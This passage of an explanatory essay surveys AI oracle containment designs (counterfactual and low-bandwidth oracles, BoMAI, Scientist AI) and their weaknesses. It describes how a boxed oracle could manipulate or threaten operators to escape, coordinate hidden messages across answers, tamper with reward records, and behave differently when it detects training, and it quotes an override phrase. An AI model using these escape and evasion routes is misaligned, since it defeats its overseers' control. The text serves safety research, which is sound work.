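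The most useful part of Yampolskiy's argument is the conflict between control and safety, because it would remain even if engineers could prove anything they wanted about an oracle. An oracle that answered every question truthfully would help malicious users. If it refused dangerous questions, whoever wrote its rules would control it, rather than its users. Yampolskiy considers malicious users an especially hard problem for anyone who thinks AI is controllable.

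## Can an oracle be rewarded so that it gains nothing by manipulation?

In theory, developers can reward an oracle so that it gains nothing by manipulating its readers, as long as it optimizes only for its reward on the current question. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that do this. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of permitted answers.

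Both designs start from a pessimistic model, because nobody knows how good a superintelligence would be at manipulating people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. Escape earns the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle always gives that answer. They also assume that the box itself is perfect, so the oracle can escape only by influencing the reader. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with an oracle that is weaker or less eager to escape.

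### The counterfactual oracle

Operators could make an oracle harmless by deleting every answer unread, but then it would be useless and would have no reason to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle avoids both problems with a random draw.

1. Someone asks a question whose answer software will be able to look up later, such as the price of a share in three months.
2. The oracle answers, without knowing how the draw will turn out.
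3. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.
4. Occasionally, perhaps once in 100 questions, the draw hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Software waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

A manipulative answer can work only if someone reads it, and the oracle gets zero reward whenever its answer is read. If the answer is erased unread, the oracle gets more reward for being accurate. It therefore does best by answering as if nobody would read the answer.

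The reward is *R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*). Here *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I*_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. With the quadratic score −(*F* − *o*)², the expected reward is

probability of erasure × [−(*m* − *o*)² − *v*],

where *m* is the expected value of *F* given an erasure, and *v* is its variance. Neither depends on *o*, because nobody has read it. The best answer is therefore *o* = *m*. The oracle that favored a bank run could raise its score by making the outcome more certain, but this one can't change *v*.

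Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to reach the same conclusion. When people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world but has no incentive to, because its reward is always zero. When the answer stays hidden, the oracle has an incentive to influence the world but cannot do so.

A counterfactual oracle can give long answers. One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. The oracle can also name the most likely outcome and state its probability. Under one suitable scoring rule, honestly stating a probability *p* earns an average score of *p*², so naming an outcome with a 60% chance earns an average of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

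A lower erasure rate lets people read more of the oracle's answers but gives it less to learn from. At 1%, it learns from only one question in 100, and each result may take months to arrive. Developers could train it on past data first, then use erasures to keep it up to date.

### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned fixed profits ranging from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast.

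Suppose a company would earn 6 if the oracle published no forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast *x* comes true only if *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published forecasts. Once the network had learned the unannounced profits perfectly, each published forecast was too low by 30% of the unannounced profit, or 7.5 for the most profitable company.

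A counterfactual oracle gives accurate answers about a world slightly different from the one its readers live in, which is sometimes what they need. In the intensive care unit described earlier, the oracle would say that a patient has a 90% risk of death if nobody sees the forecast, which is a good reason to provide extra care. An investor who wanted only the most profitable of the 26 companies would also choose correctly, because the announcements don't change the companies' ranking. But a company that planned its budget around the forecast of 6 would be wrong by almost a third.

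The experiment confirms that the reward formula works as intended, but it does not test whether the formula prevents manipulation, because the network was too simple to plan and none of its possible answers could have freed it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to escape, but its list of permitted answers doesn't include one that would free it. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Developers could allow more answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones.

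People read every answer from this oracle, so its reward can depend on what happens after they act. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle picks which of *n* companies' shares will perform best over the next week. If its choice finishes in place *r*, the oracle earns (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The reward can also depend on human judgment. If the oracle recommends a research project, people can fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

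The short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the oracle names a little-known company, investors may buy its shares and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Questions are worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current question. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could spread a dangerous message across several individually harmless answers.

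Using a separate oracle for each part of an answer can create the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe. There are only 32, so they could check each one. They then ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits, and get five bits from each of two oracles. Nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them might persuade people to release both oracles. If people can judge the answer only after they have both halves, each oracle can supply its half of the dangerous message on the chance that the other does the same.

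Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first half and rewarding the first oracle before asking the second one anything. This works only for questions that people can divide into parts and check separately. Developers could also combine the two designs by making both oracles counterfactual. Each would then earn a reward only when its half was hidden, in which case nobody could read the full message.

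### Resets, short answers and indifference

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already discussed resets and yes-or-no answers in 2012. A reset after each question prevents an oracle from remembering a plan, but it doesn't change what the oracle is trying to achieve. An oracle that cared about later questions could begin a plan and expect its reset copies, reasoning as it does, to continue the plan without remembering it. Limiting the reward to the current question removes the motive for such a plan, so operators have reason to use both precautions.

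The counterfactual oracle also uses indifference. A system is indifferent to an event if its expected reward is the same whether or not the event happens, so the system has no reason to cause or prevent the event. A counterfactual oracle is indifferent to what its readers do, because its reward is zero once they have the answer.

The oracle may care whether anyone reads its answer. Under the quadratic score, a perfect forecast earns zero after an erasure and any error makes the reward negative, so the oracle would be better off if erasures never happened. A scoring rule with only positive rewards would make it prefer erasures. In either case, developers need to decide when to erase answers using a random draw that the oracle can neither influence nor predict. If it could predict the draw, it could answer accurately before erasures and say anything it liked the rest of the time.

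### Does the oracle describe the right world?

Hiding an oracle's answer may change more than whether people see it. Suppose a city has relied on an oracle's flood forecasts for years, and one day no forecast appears. Engineers might lower the reservoir as a precaution, and the oracle would have to predict the flood that followed. If answers were erased more often, people would develop a routine for handling the erasures, but they would also lose more answers.

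Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, makes a more basic objection. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation they are not in. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer. But several answers may then be correct, as with the bank run, and the oracle would influence events by picking one.

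In Heitzig's solution, the oracle reports a set of values. The first is the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer. The oracle then keeps adding the values that would result if people adopted any of those already in the set, alone or in combination, until no new ones appear. This rule determines the whole set, so the oracle has no choice about what to report.

In simple cases, the result is a range between the value if no forecast were announced and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would approach. The company would earn 6 if no forecast were announced, and repeated forecasts would rise from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and approach 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". If investors settled on 8, the company would earn 9, still within the range.

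This answer represents the effect of publication more honestly than a bare 6 does, but it is less precise. To give it, the oracle must truthfully estimate how people would react to every possible answer. Heitzig notes that truthful sets are difficult to reward with a proper scoring rule, so his proposal can't simply replace the counterfactual oracle's reward.

Developers could also train an ordinary predictor and ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests such questions for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals. But if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, an answer's probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. Actually erasing some answers avoids this problem, because the situation then sometimes happens and software can check the answer. The paper also proposes that a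 second copy of the AI, which cannot change the answer, judge whether revealing it would do harm.

### Goals that outlast the question

The safety argument for a counterfactual oracle fails if the oracle isn't myopic. As Hudson and Treutlein point out, it might then distort its answers to get easier questions later. Giving zero reward for answers that people read would not prevent this, because the oracle would earn its reward on later questions whose answers are erased.

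Developers can shut the oracle down after each question, but this doesn't ensure that its goals are limited to that question. A system whose inner goals don't depend on the reward would be even harder to control, because changing the reward formula wouldn't change its incentives.

A reward of zero may also mislead an oracle during training. In theory, an oracle that understands the formula ignores the cases in which people read its answer. In practice, a learning system that receives zero for thousands of different answers might treat them all as perfect, because a perfect forecast earns zero under the quadratic score. Developers can avoid this by training only on answers that nobody has read, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in the company experiment.

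### Several oracles at once

Two counterfactual oracles can recreate the self-fulfilling forecasts that each was designed to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

The same thing could happen with the company that would earn 6 if no forecast were published. If one oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the other should predict 7.8, because investors will react to the published forecast. The first oracle should then predict 8.88, and so on. If investors react to either forecast in the same way, both oracles can settle only on 10.5. With many oracles, hiding one answer would make almost no difference to what the public knew.

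A single oracle can cause the same problem if people keep asking it the same question. After an erasure, users who need the answer will be tempted to ask again in slightly different words. The oracle may then answer the original question as if people would soon read its reply to the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask a second oracle the question after an erasure.

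If all oracles used the same random draw, their answers could be withheld at the same time. But this would require rival companies, and perhaps rival governments, to cooperate and go without an answer when they most wanted one. Cheating would be tempting, because anyone who secretly kept an oracle running would know something nobody else did.

Developers could instead ask each oracle to imagine a world in which oracles can't exist. Hudson and Treutlein say this would prevent the interaction, but they don't know how to train an oracle to do it. Although developers can hide an answer, they can't create a world without oracles to check the forecasts against. Forecasts about such a world might also be less useful. For instance, that world could still produce good research on AI safety, but forecasts about it would tell governments little about how to delay dangerous AI.

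### Questions nobody can score

A counterfactual oracle needs questions that software can score without human help. Software can easily look up share prices. For the question "Will this treatment work?", doctors have to promise to test the treatment if an erasure occurs, so that the software has a result to compare with the answer. For "Is this design for a superintelligence safe?", there may be no test that anyone would dare to run.

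In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for counterfactual oracles were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 prize in this category.

For example, a city could ask for the report that a team of engineers would write after studying its bridges for a year. If an erasure occurred, the engineers would do the study and software would compare their report with the oracle's. With an erasure rate of 1%, the city would pay for about one study per 100 questions and get the other 99 reports immediately.

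Armstrong's announcement, *Contest*, suggests a similar way to choose a research team. The oracle is asked to name the team most likely to outperform a rival. If its answer stays hidden, the funders pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare their work.

An oracle that predicts human work will also predict human mistakes, so its answers may be no better than what people could eventually produce. After an erasure, people might also use another AI to do the work. If that AI were misaligned, the oracle could imitate it, as could the predictor asked for next year's safety paper.

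The scoring software is another weakness, because Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate it. That assumption is reasonable for a program that subtracts one number from another, but much less so for a language model that grades reports, since the oracle might find wording that earns high marks for a bad answer.

### A short-horizon agent in a sealed room

If people judged the answers, an oracle could be asked a wider range of questions, but a person who has read an answer can act on it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) deals with this by putting that person, the operator, in a sealed room with the computer. The system, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is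 closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

BoMAI tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until he leaves the room. By then, the rewards for the episode are final, so power outside the room would come too late to increase them. This gives BoMAI no incentive to escape, even though the operator reads everything it writes and can reward it for something as hard to score as a good argument.

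The computer's record of the rewards creates a loophole. BoMAI might treat the recorded number as its reward, and persuade the operator to start something outside that would eventually lead to someone changing that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the record, the recorded number has always matched the actual reward, so BoMAI's experience can't reveal the error.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) try to close this loophole by making BoMAI favor explanations of its experience that need little memory during an episode. They assume that keeping track of events outside the room takes more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Given this assumption, they prove that a strong enough penalty on memory makes it almost certain that BoMAI will eventually stop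 believing that outside events can affect its current reward.

Cohen and colleagues have limited evidence for the assumption. They looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs generally used larger networks for larger environments. The widest layer had 20 units for a task described by two numbers, but 1,600 for a difficult walking task described by 24. They don't claim that this settles the matter, and none of the comparisons tested what happens when a program must model the outside world as well as the room.

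The theorem also applies only in the long run, so it does not guarantee that BoMAI is safe at the start. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world. The paper that introduced it expresses the hope that developers can transfer its main features to practical systems. One of those features, maximizing reward only within the current episode, is part of BoMAI's definition, but developers would have to find a way to train it into a neural network.

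Even if the theorem holds, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think this is manageable, because an AI with no ambitions outside the room lets people learn by trial and error. If a proposal proved faulty, the operators could ask for the best argument against the next one. This seems too optimistic for answers that could do great damage before anyone found the fault, since an AI that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to protect it.

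BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left the room, since BoMAI can act outside only through him. This is a good reply as long as the operator recognizes what BoMAI is trying to get him to do.

Two variants are meant to make the answers more truthful. In one, two AIs debate in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the operator forecasts an event after the conversation, and BoMAI tries to make that forecast as accurate as possible. A convincing falsehood would then usually lower its reward.

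### Practicing with untrustworthy advisers

Developers could get any of these designs wrong, so people would still have to decide whether to trust an oracle's answers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, proposes using chess to practice this decision. A player receives advice from an AI that plays far better than they do. The AI's goal may be for the player to win or to lose, and the player knows only how likely each is. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice, then decides whether to change it, so researchers can see when the advice makes a difference.

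Advice can be worth following even if the adviser is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which one. A player who guesses has a 10% chance of winning. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice at least doubles the player's chance of winning. A chess player who is about to lose is in a similar position. Such cases reveal little about how to judge advice, so Miller and his coauthors want to identify them and set them aside.

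They also use doors to explain when good advice should earn trust. Suppose the player opens two doors in turn, and there is one large prize and one small one. If the adviser leads the player to the large prize first, the player can trust the next suggestion, because a hostile adviser would not give up the large prize just to withhold the small one. But if one door hides a trap that works only on the second turn and does much more harm than the large prize does good, a hostile adviser would give up the prize to lead the player into the trap. Good advice on the first turn then no longer shows that the adviser is friendly. Likewise, years of correct answers are weak evidence that an oracle is friendly if it could gain more from a single later lie than it gave up by being helpful.

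The proposal came without experiments, but people have since run related ones. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a human player, helped by one honest human adviser and misled by two deceptive ones, faced the chess program Komodo 12. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers their roles privately. A single game can't show how often people would recognize the honest adviser. Chess players can also learn from how earlier suggestions turned out, which is often impossible for someone who asks an oracle about the distant future.

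Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested AI advice in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and form alliances. They adapted CICERO, an AI that plays at a superhuman level, to suggest moves and messages. In a dozen games, its advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes do better than them. Reading the advice could help even players who did not follow it. But the advice was meant to help, so the players did not have to work out whether their adviser was hostile.

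A full test would require developers to train AIs to deceive people, which has dangers of its own. Miller and his coauthors imagine a simulation in which an adviser tries to get a player to design a bridge with a hidden flaw. Someone might later build a real bridge from the plans, by mistake or to cause harm. They also worry that developers who learned to outwit a chess adviser might become overconfident about handling a general superintelligence.

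## Can a predictor be trained so that it never acquires goals?

Nobody has yet trained such a predictor, but Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a way to do it, with a design called Scientist AI. In 2026 they published a theorem that puts an upper limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor. The limit depends on two numbers that nobody has measured, so the theorem gives conditions under which the design would be safe but doesn't show that it meets them.

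*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI in 2025, combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. That June, Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* that Bengio had launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build the system. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Bengio was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. LawZero published the theorem that July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

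Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed and might have goals. LawZero wants to make goals unlikely to form. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), divides agency into the actions available to a system, its preferences about the world, and its intelligence. A box restricts only the actions. Scientist AI would also lack preferences, while being as intelligent as possible. Its network starts with random numbers, so it has no coherent goals at first. Training moves it toward an ideal reasoner that also has none, so the danger is that it picks up goals during training.

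### Turning claims into evidence

Suppose people disagree about whether a herbal extract lowers blood pressure. The manufacturer's website and 5,000 forum posts say it does, but a cardiologist has written an article calling it useless. There are also blood pressure readings from a trial in which 400 patients took either the extract or a placebo, and the two groups did equally well.

An ordinary language model learns to continue texts like these, so the 5,000 posts make it more likely to write that the extract works. Scientist AI's developers would first rewrite the data, a step they call contextualization. "The extract lowers blood pressure" would become "The manufacturer stated on its website in March 2025 that the extract lowers blood pressure." The new sentence is true even if the extract is useless. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is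 neither true nor false, would become a true statement that a certain person said hello.

A separate factual format contains only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. The trial's blood pressure readings would go into this format, but its authors' conclusion about the extract would not, because it is an interpretation. Users would later ask their questions in the factual format, to find out whether the extract lowers blood pressure rather than what someone would say about it.

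### Estimating what is true

Whether the extract works is a latent variable, something the system can't observe and has to infer. When a record contains a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it, and it also looks for other explanations. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people who say the Earth is flat. Even a large number of them would not lead the system to conclude that it is, because their having false beliefs would explain what they say and fit everything else known about the planet.

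The system should combine the evidence using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability held before seeing the evidence (the prior) to one that accounts for it (the posterior). Suppose the prior probability that the extract works is 50%. The chance of seeing this many enthusiastic posts is 90% if it works and 80% if it doesn't, since advertising and wishful thinking also produce them. The posts raise the probability only to 53%. The chance of the trial result is 5% if the extract works and 60% if it doesn't. With both pieces of evidence, the odds that it works are (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × (0.05 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.094 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%.

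No computer can do this exactly for every possible statement. Bengio and colleagues write the ideal answer as

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is its context, *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records. A neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate *P*ₙ. Developers have to choose a measure of error, or loss, that falls to zero only when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question. *Q* is honest in their sense if it reports what the prior and the data support, whatever effect its answer will have. An honest answer can still be wrong.

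A second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help answer the question, such as that the extract contains a compound that relaxes blood vessels. Suppose *Q* gives this statement a 10% probability, and gives the extract a 60% chance of working if the statement is true and a 3% chance if it is false. The probability that the extract works is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 9%. In practice, the system would average over a sample of suggestions, which users could read as an explanation of the answer.

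Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer, which makes suggestions, doesn't have to be as trustworthy as *Q*, which judges them, because *Q* can give a misleading suggestion a low probability. But the Explainer could also mislead by omission. If it never suggested that the extract interacts with a common heart drug, *Q* might not take the interaction into account.

### Withholding risky answers

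A scaffold around *Q* releases or withholds each answer. It uses *Q* as a guardrail, querying it for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if no answer is given. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. *Q* estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

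The rule compares log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose someone asks whether 40 grams of the extract would kill an adult without leaving a trace, and answering would raise the chance of a poisoning from 0.01% to 1%. The odds rise about a hundredfold, so the log-odds rise by 4.6. If the designers allow only rises below 0.7, about a doubling of the odds, the scaffold returns no prediction. It would still release the 9% estimate about blood pressure, because releasing it hardly affects the chance of a poisoning.

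This rule works only when withholding an answer is safe. If someone had already swallowed 40 grams and asked whether to go to a hospital, they could die without an answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a different threshold.

The scaffold also deals with predictions that change what they predict. For the bank described earlier, either 20% or 95% would be a correct forecast once published. The scaffold would choose between them using a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The designers still have to decide what counts as harm, but other people can inspect their decision.

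If no forecast would be correct once published, the scaffold can choose the one closest to being correct. In the intensive care unit, following that rule alone would produce 70%, the same false forecast a score-maximizing oracle would give, and the patient would not get extra care. The designers would need to add a rule that accounts for the patient's survival.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

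Training is consequence-invariant if the real-world effects of a predictor's answers never influence which predictor the developers end up with. Bengio and colleagues' version of this requirement forbids developers to:

- reward a predictor for what happens after it answers, as reinforcement learning often does;
- train it to give answers that users like;
- choose between saved versions of it according to how their forecasts turned out once people used them;
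- reward it for effects that someone only expects or hopes for;
- feed the effects of its answers back into the same training run.

These rules apply to good effects too. Developers couldn't reward a predictor for leading patients to take a better drug through its answer about the extract. But the rules still allow the predictor to learn to answer questions about consequences, which the guardrail needs. They also allow developers to record the effects of its answers as ordinary data for training a later predictor.

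The rule about saved versions would stop the company in the earlier example from selecting forecasters by their scores on live questions. The same kind of selection between projects is harder to prevent. If one predictor's answers led to a disaster, its developers would surely change the design before training another, so the choice of design would depend on the answers' consequences even if neither training run did.

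Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective in which one part would train the predictor to explain past data and another to draw conclusions about the future from those explanations. A "stop-gradient", an instruction that blocks corrections from passing backward, would keep errors about the future from altering the predictor's beliefs about the past. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether this objective meets their full mathematical definition.

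That definition involves swapping the labels of future outcomes that are equally likely given the past. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabeled version the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces any chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Its forecasts would always be accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the steering.

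A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because it has to treat up and down as mirror images. If it announced a 75% chance of a rise at −3, it would have to announce 25% at 3, whereas the steering predictor announces 75% at both. But the definition doesn't exclude all steering. A predictor that pushed the number toward zero from both sides would meet the definition, because that behavior is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also admit that whether a training process meets the definition is hard to check from outside.

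### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if developers never reward a predictor for influencing the world, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that, at every stage of training,

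probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. If we generated an enormous number of random networks and sorted them into narrow bands by loss, *R*_shell would be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

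Suppose at most one in a billion networks in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous networks at most 1,000 times as common. The probability of ending up with one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out, since no probability exceeds 1.

The proof is short. Training can move networks from one band to another, but the dangerous fraction within each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall fraction is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either.

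An enrichment of a billion is conceivable, because training can find very rare networks. Hardly any random networks predict well, yet training reliably produces one that does. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare only networks with similar losses. Training strongly favors a low loss, but they argue that there is no reason for it to favor dangerous networks over equally accurate safe ones. *C*_bad would be large only if something else that affects training, such as how the loss changes when the network's parameters change slightly, distinguished the dangerous networks from the rest.

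### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 dangerous replies, and the guardrail would have to classify all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

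This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often related, because the same numbers in the network affect many answers. A predictor that had failed to learn that isolation is bad for people might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be 1%.

A more detailed version of the argument treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a billion dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for some harm. If errors point in random directions, those 10,000 account for 1/100,000 of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least ten times that much, Bengio and colleagues' formula implies that fewer than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues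 acknowledge that the fraction could be far higher if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes.

Nobody can calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad for a real system. Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claims by training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. But as with the spot checks described earlier, finding none among 1,000 predictors would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. To bring that figure down to one in a million, researchers would need about three million predictors and a reliable way to recognize a dangerous one.

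A simpler argument doesn't depend on *C*_bad being small. With enough computing power, *Q* should approach the ideal posterior *P*ₙ, so a system that uses *Q* should become as safe as one that uses *P*ₙ. This argument doesn't cover the intermediate predictors produced during training. It also assumes that a guardrail using *P*ₙ would be adequate, which isn't guaranteed even if every answer passes the test. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole system a risk budget and dividing it among the answers.

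### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself is misaligned. It doesn't cover misuse, such as a poisoner using an honest answer about the extract, or honest errors. For example, even a perfect reasoner might call the extract safe if the trial was too small to reveal a rare side effect.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries, which are worded to make the network misjudge them. LawZero expects some familiar tricks to stop working, because the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as something somebody wrote. But this wouldn't necessarily stop someone who searched through millions of phrasings for one that *Q* gets wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact, like the rival oracles described earlier.

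To reduce misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask questions only in the factual format, and not about how people or other agents would behave. A member of the public couldn't ask, for example, what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. The restriction would also rule out many harmless questions, including whether patients would keep taking the extract.

Another limit is that the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true probability. If all the available data wrongly suggested that the extract was safe to take with blood thinners, a predictor that called it safe would not count as dangerous, no matter how many patients its answer harmed.

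### The earlier "Bayesian oracle" bound

An earlier theorem by Bengio and colleagues deals with the difference between what the evidence suggests and what is true. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had written that people can't accept a superintelligence making confidently wrong predictions about harm. A 2025 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed that a guardrail should consider every theory the evidence leaves reasonably plausible and act on the most pessimistic one.

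Suppose a patient wants to take the extract with a blood thinner, and there are three theories about the chance of serious bleeding.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of bleeding if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interaction | 90% | 0.1% |
| Weak interaction | 9.9% | 1% |
| Strong interaction | 0.1% | 30% |

The average chance of bleeding, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 0.2%. A guardrail that blocked anything above 5% would allow the combination if it used this average. A cautious guardrail would use the 30% figure and block it.

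According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2025 paper, the theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate. This works because evidence is unlikely to count heavily against a true theory. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls to 5% of that, or 0.05%, however much data arrives. A guardrail that considers every theory above 0.05% will therefore probably always include the true one. It will also include many false ones, and any of them could lead it to block a useful treatment.

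The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. According to the critique, checking this would mean checking that the system already understands the world well enough to recognize harm, which is what the guarantee was supposed to provide. LessWrong automatically rejected the critique under its ban on AI-written posts, but the objection is good. People might be able to list every plausible theory of how two drugs interact, but they couldn't list every plausible theory of how an answer might affect a society.

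The 2026 paper also assumes that one of its models is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the models can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. That makes it plausible that one of them is correct, but it doesn't show that a system with limited computing power would ever find it.

### Hidden optimizers

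Training might produce an inner optimizer with an unintended aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that this does not affect the theorem, which counts dangerous predictors regardless of why they are dangerous. To do serious harm, an inner optimizer would have to distort many safety judgments in a coordinated way, and networks that do this should be rare at any level of accuracy. It would also have to keep its aim out of the explanations people can read.

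This reply relies on the same two unmeasured numbers. The loss may offer little protection, because 10,000 errors among a billion equally weighted questions would be only 0.001% of the total. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to give questions about safety a substantial share of the weight. But an inner optimizer that could tell when it was being trained could answer those questions honestly during training and distort its answers later.

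A study of ordinary language models on LawZero's research page suggests that a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues switched off parts of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might use this as a clue, though the study doesn't show that any model does.

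The ideal posterior could also give weight to a theory in which a hidden agent produced the data, as in the argument that the universal prior is malign. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could discover such a theory by asking the predictor to explain its data. They add that a predictor that believed in such an agent would expect the agent to do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This second point is weaker against an agent that chooses the data to make a harmful answer look harmless.

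### Can software separate facts from claims?

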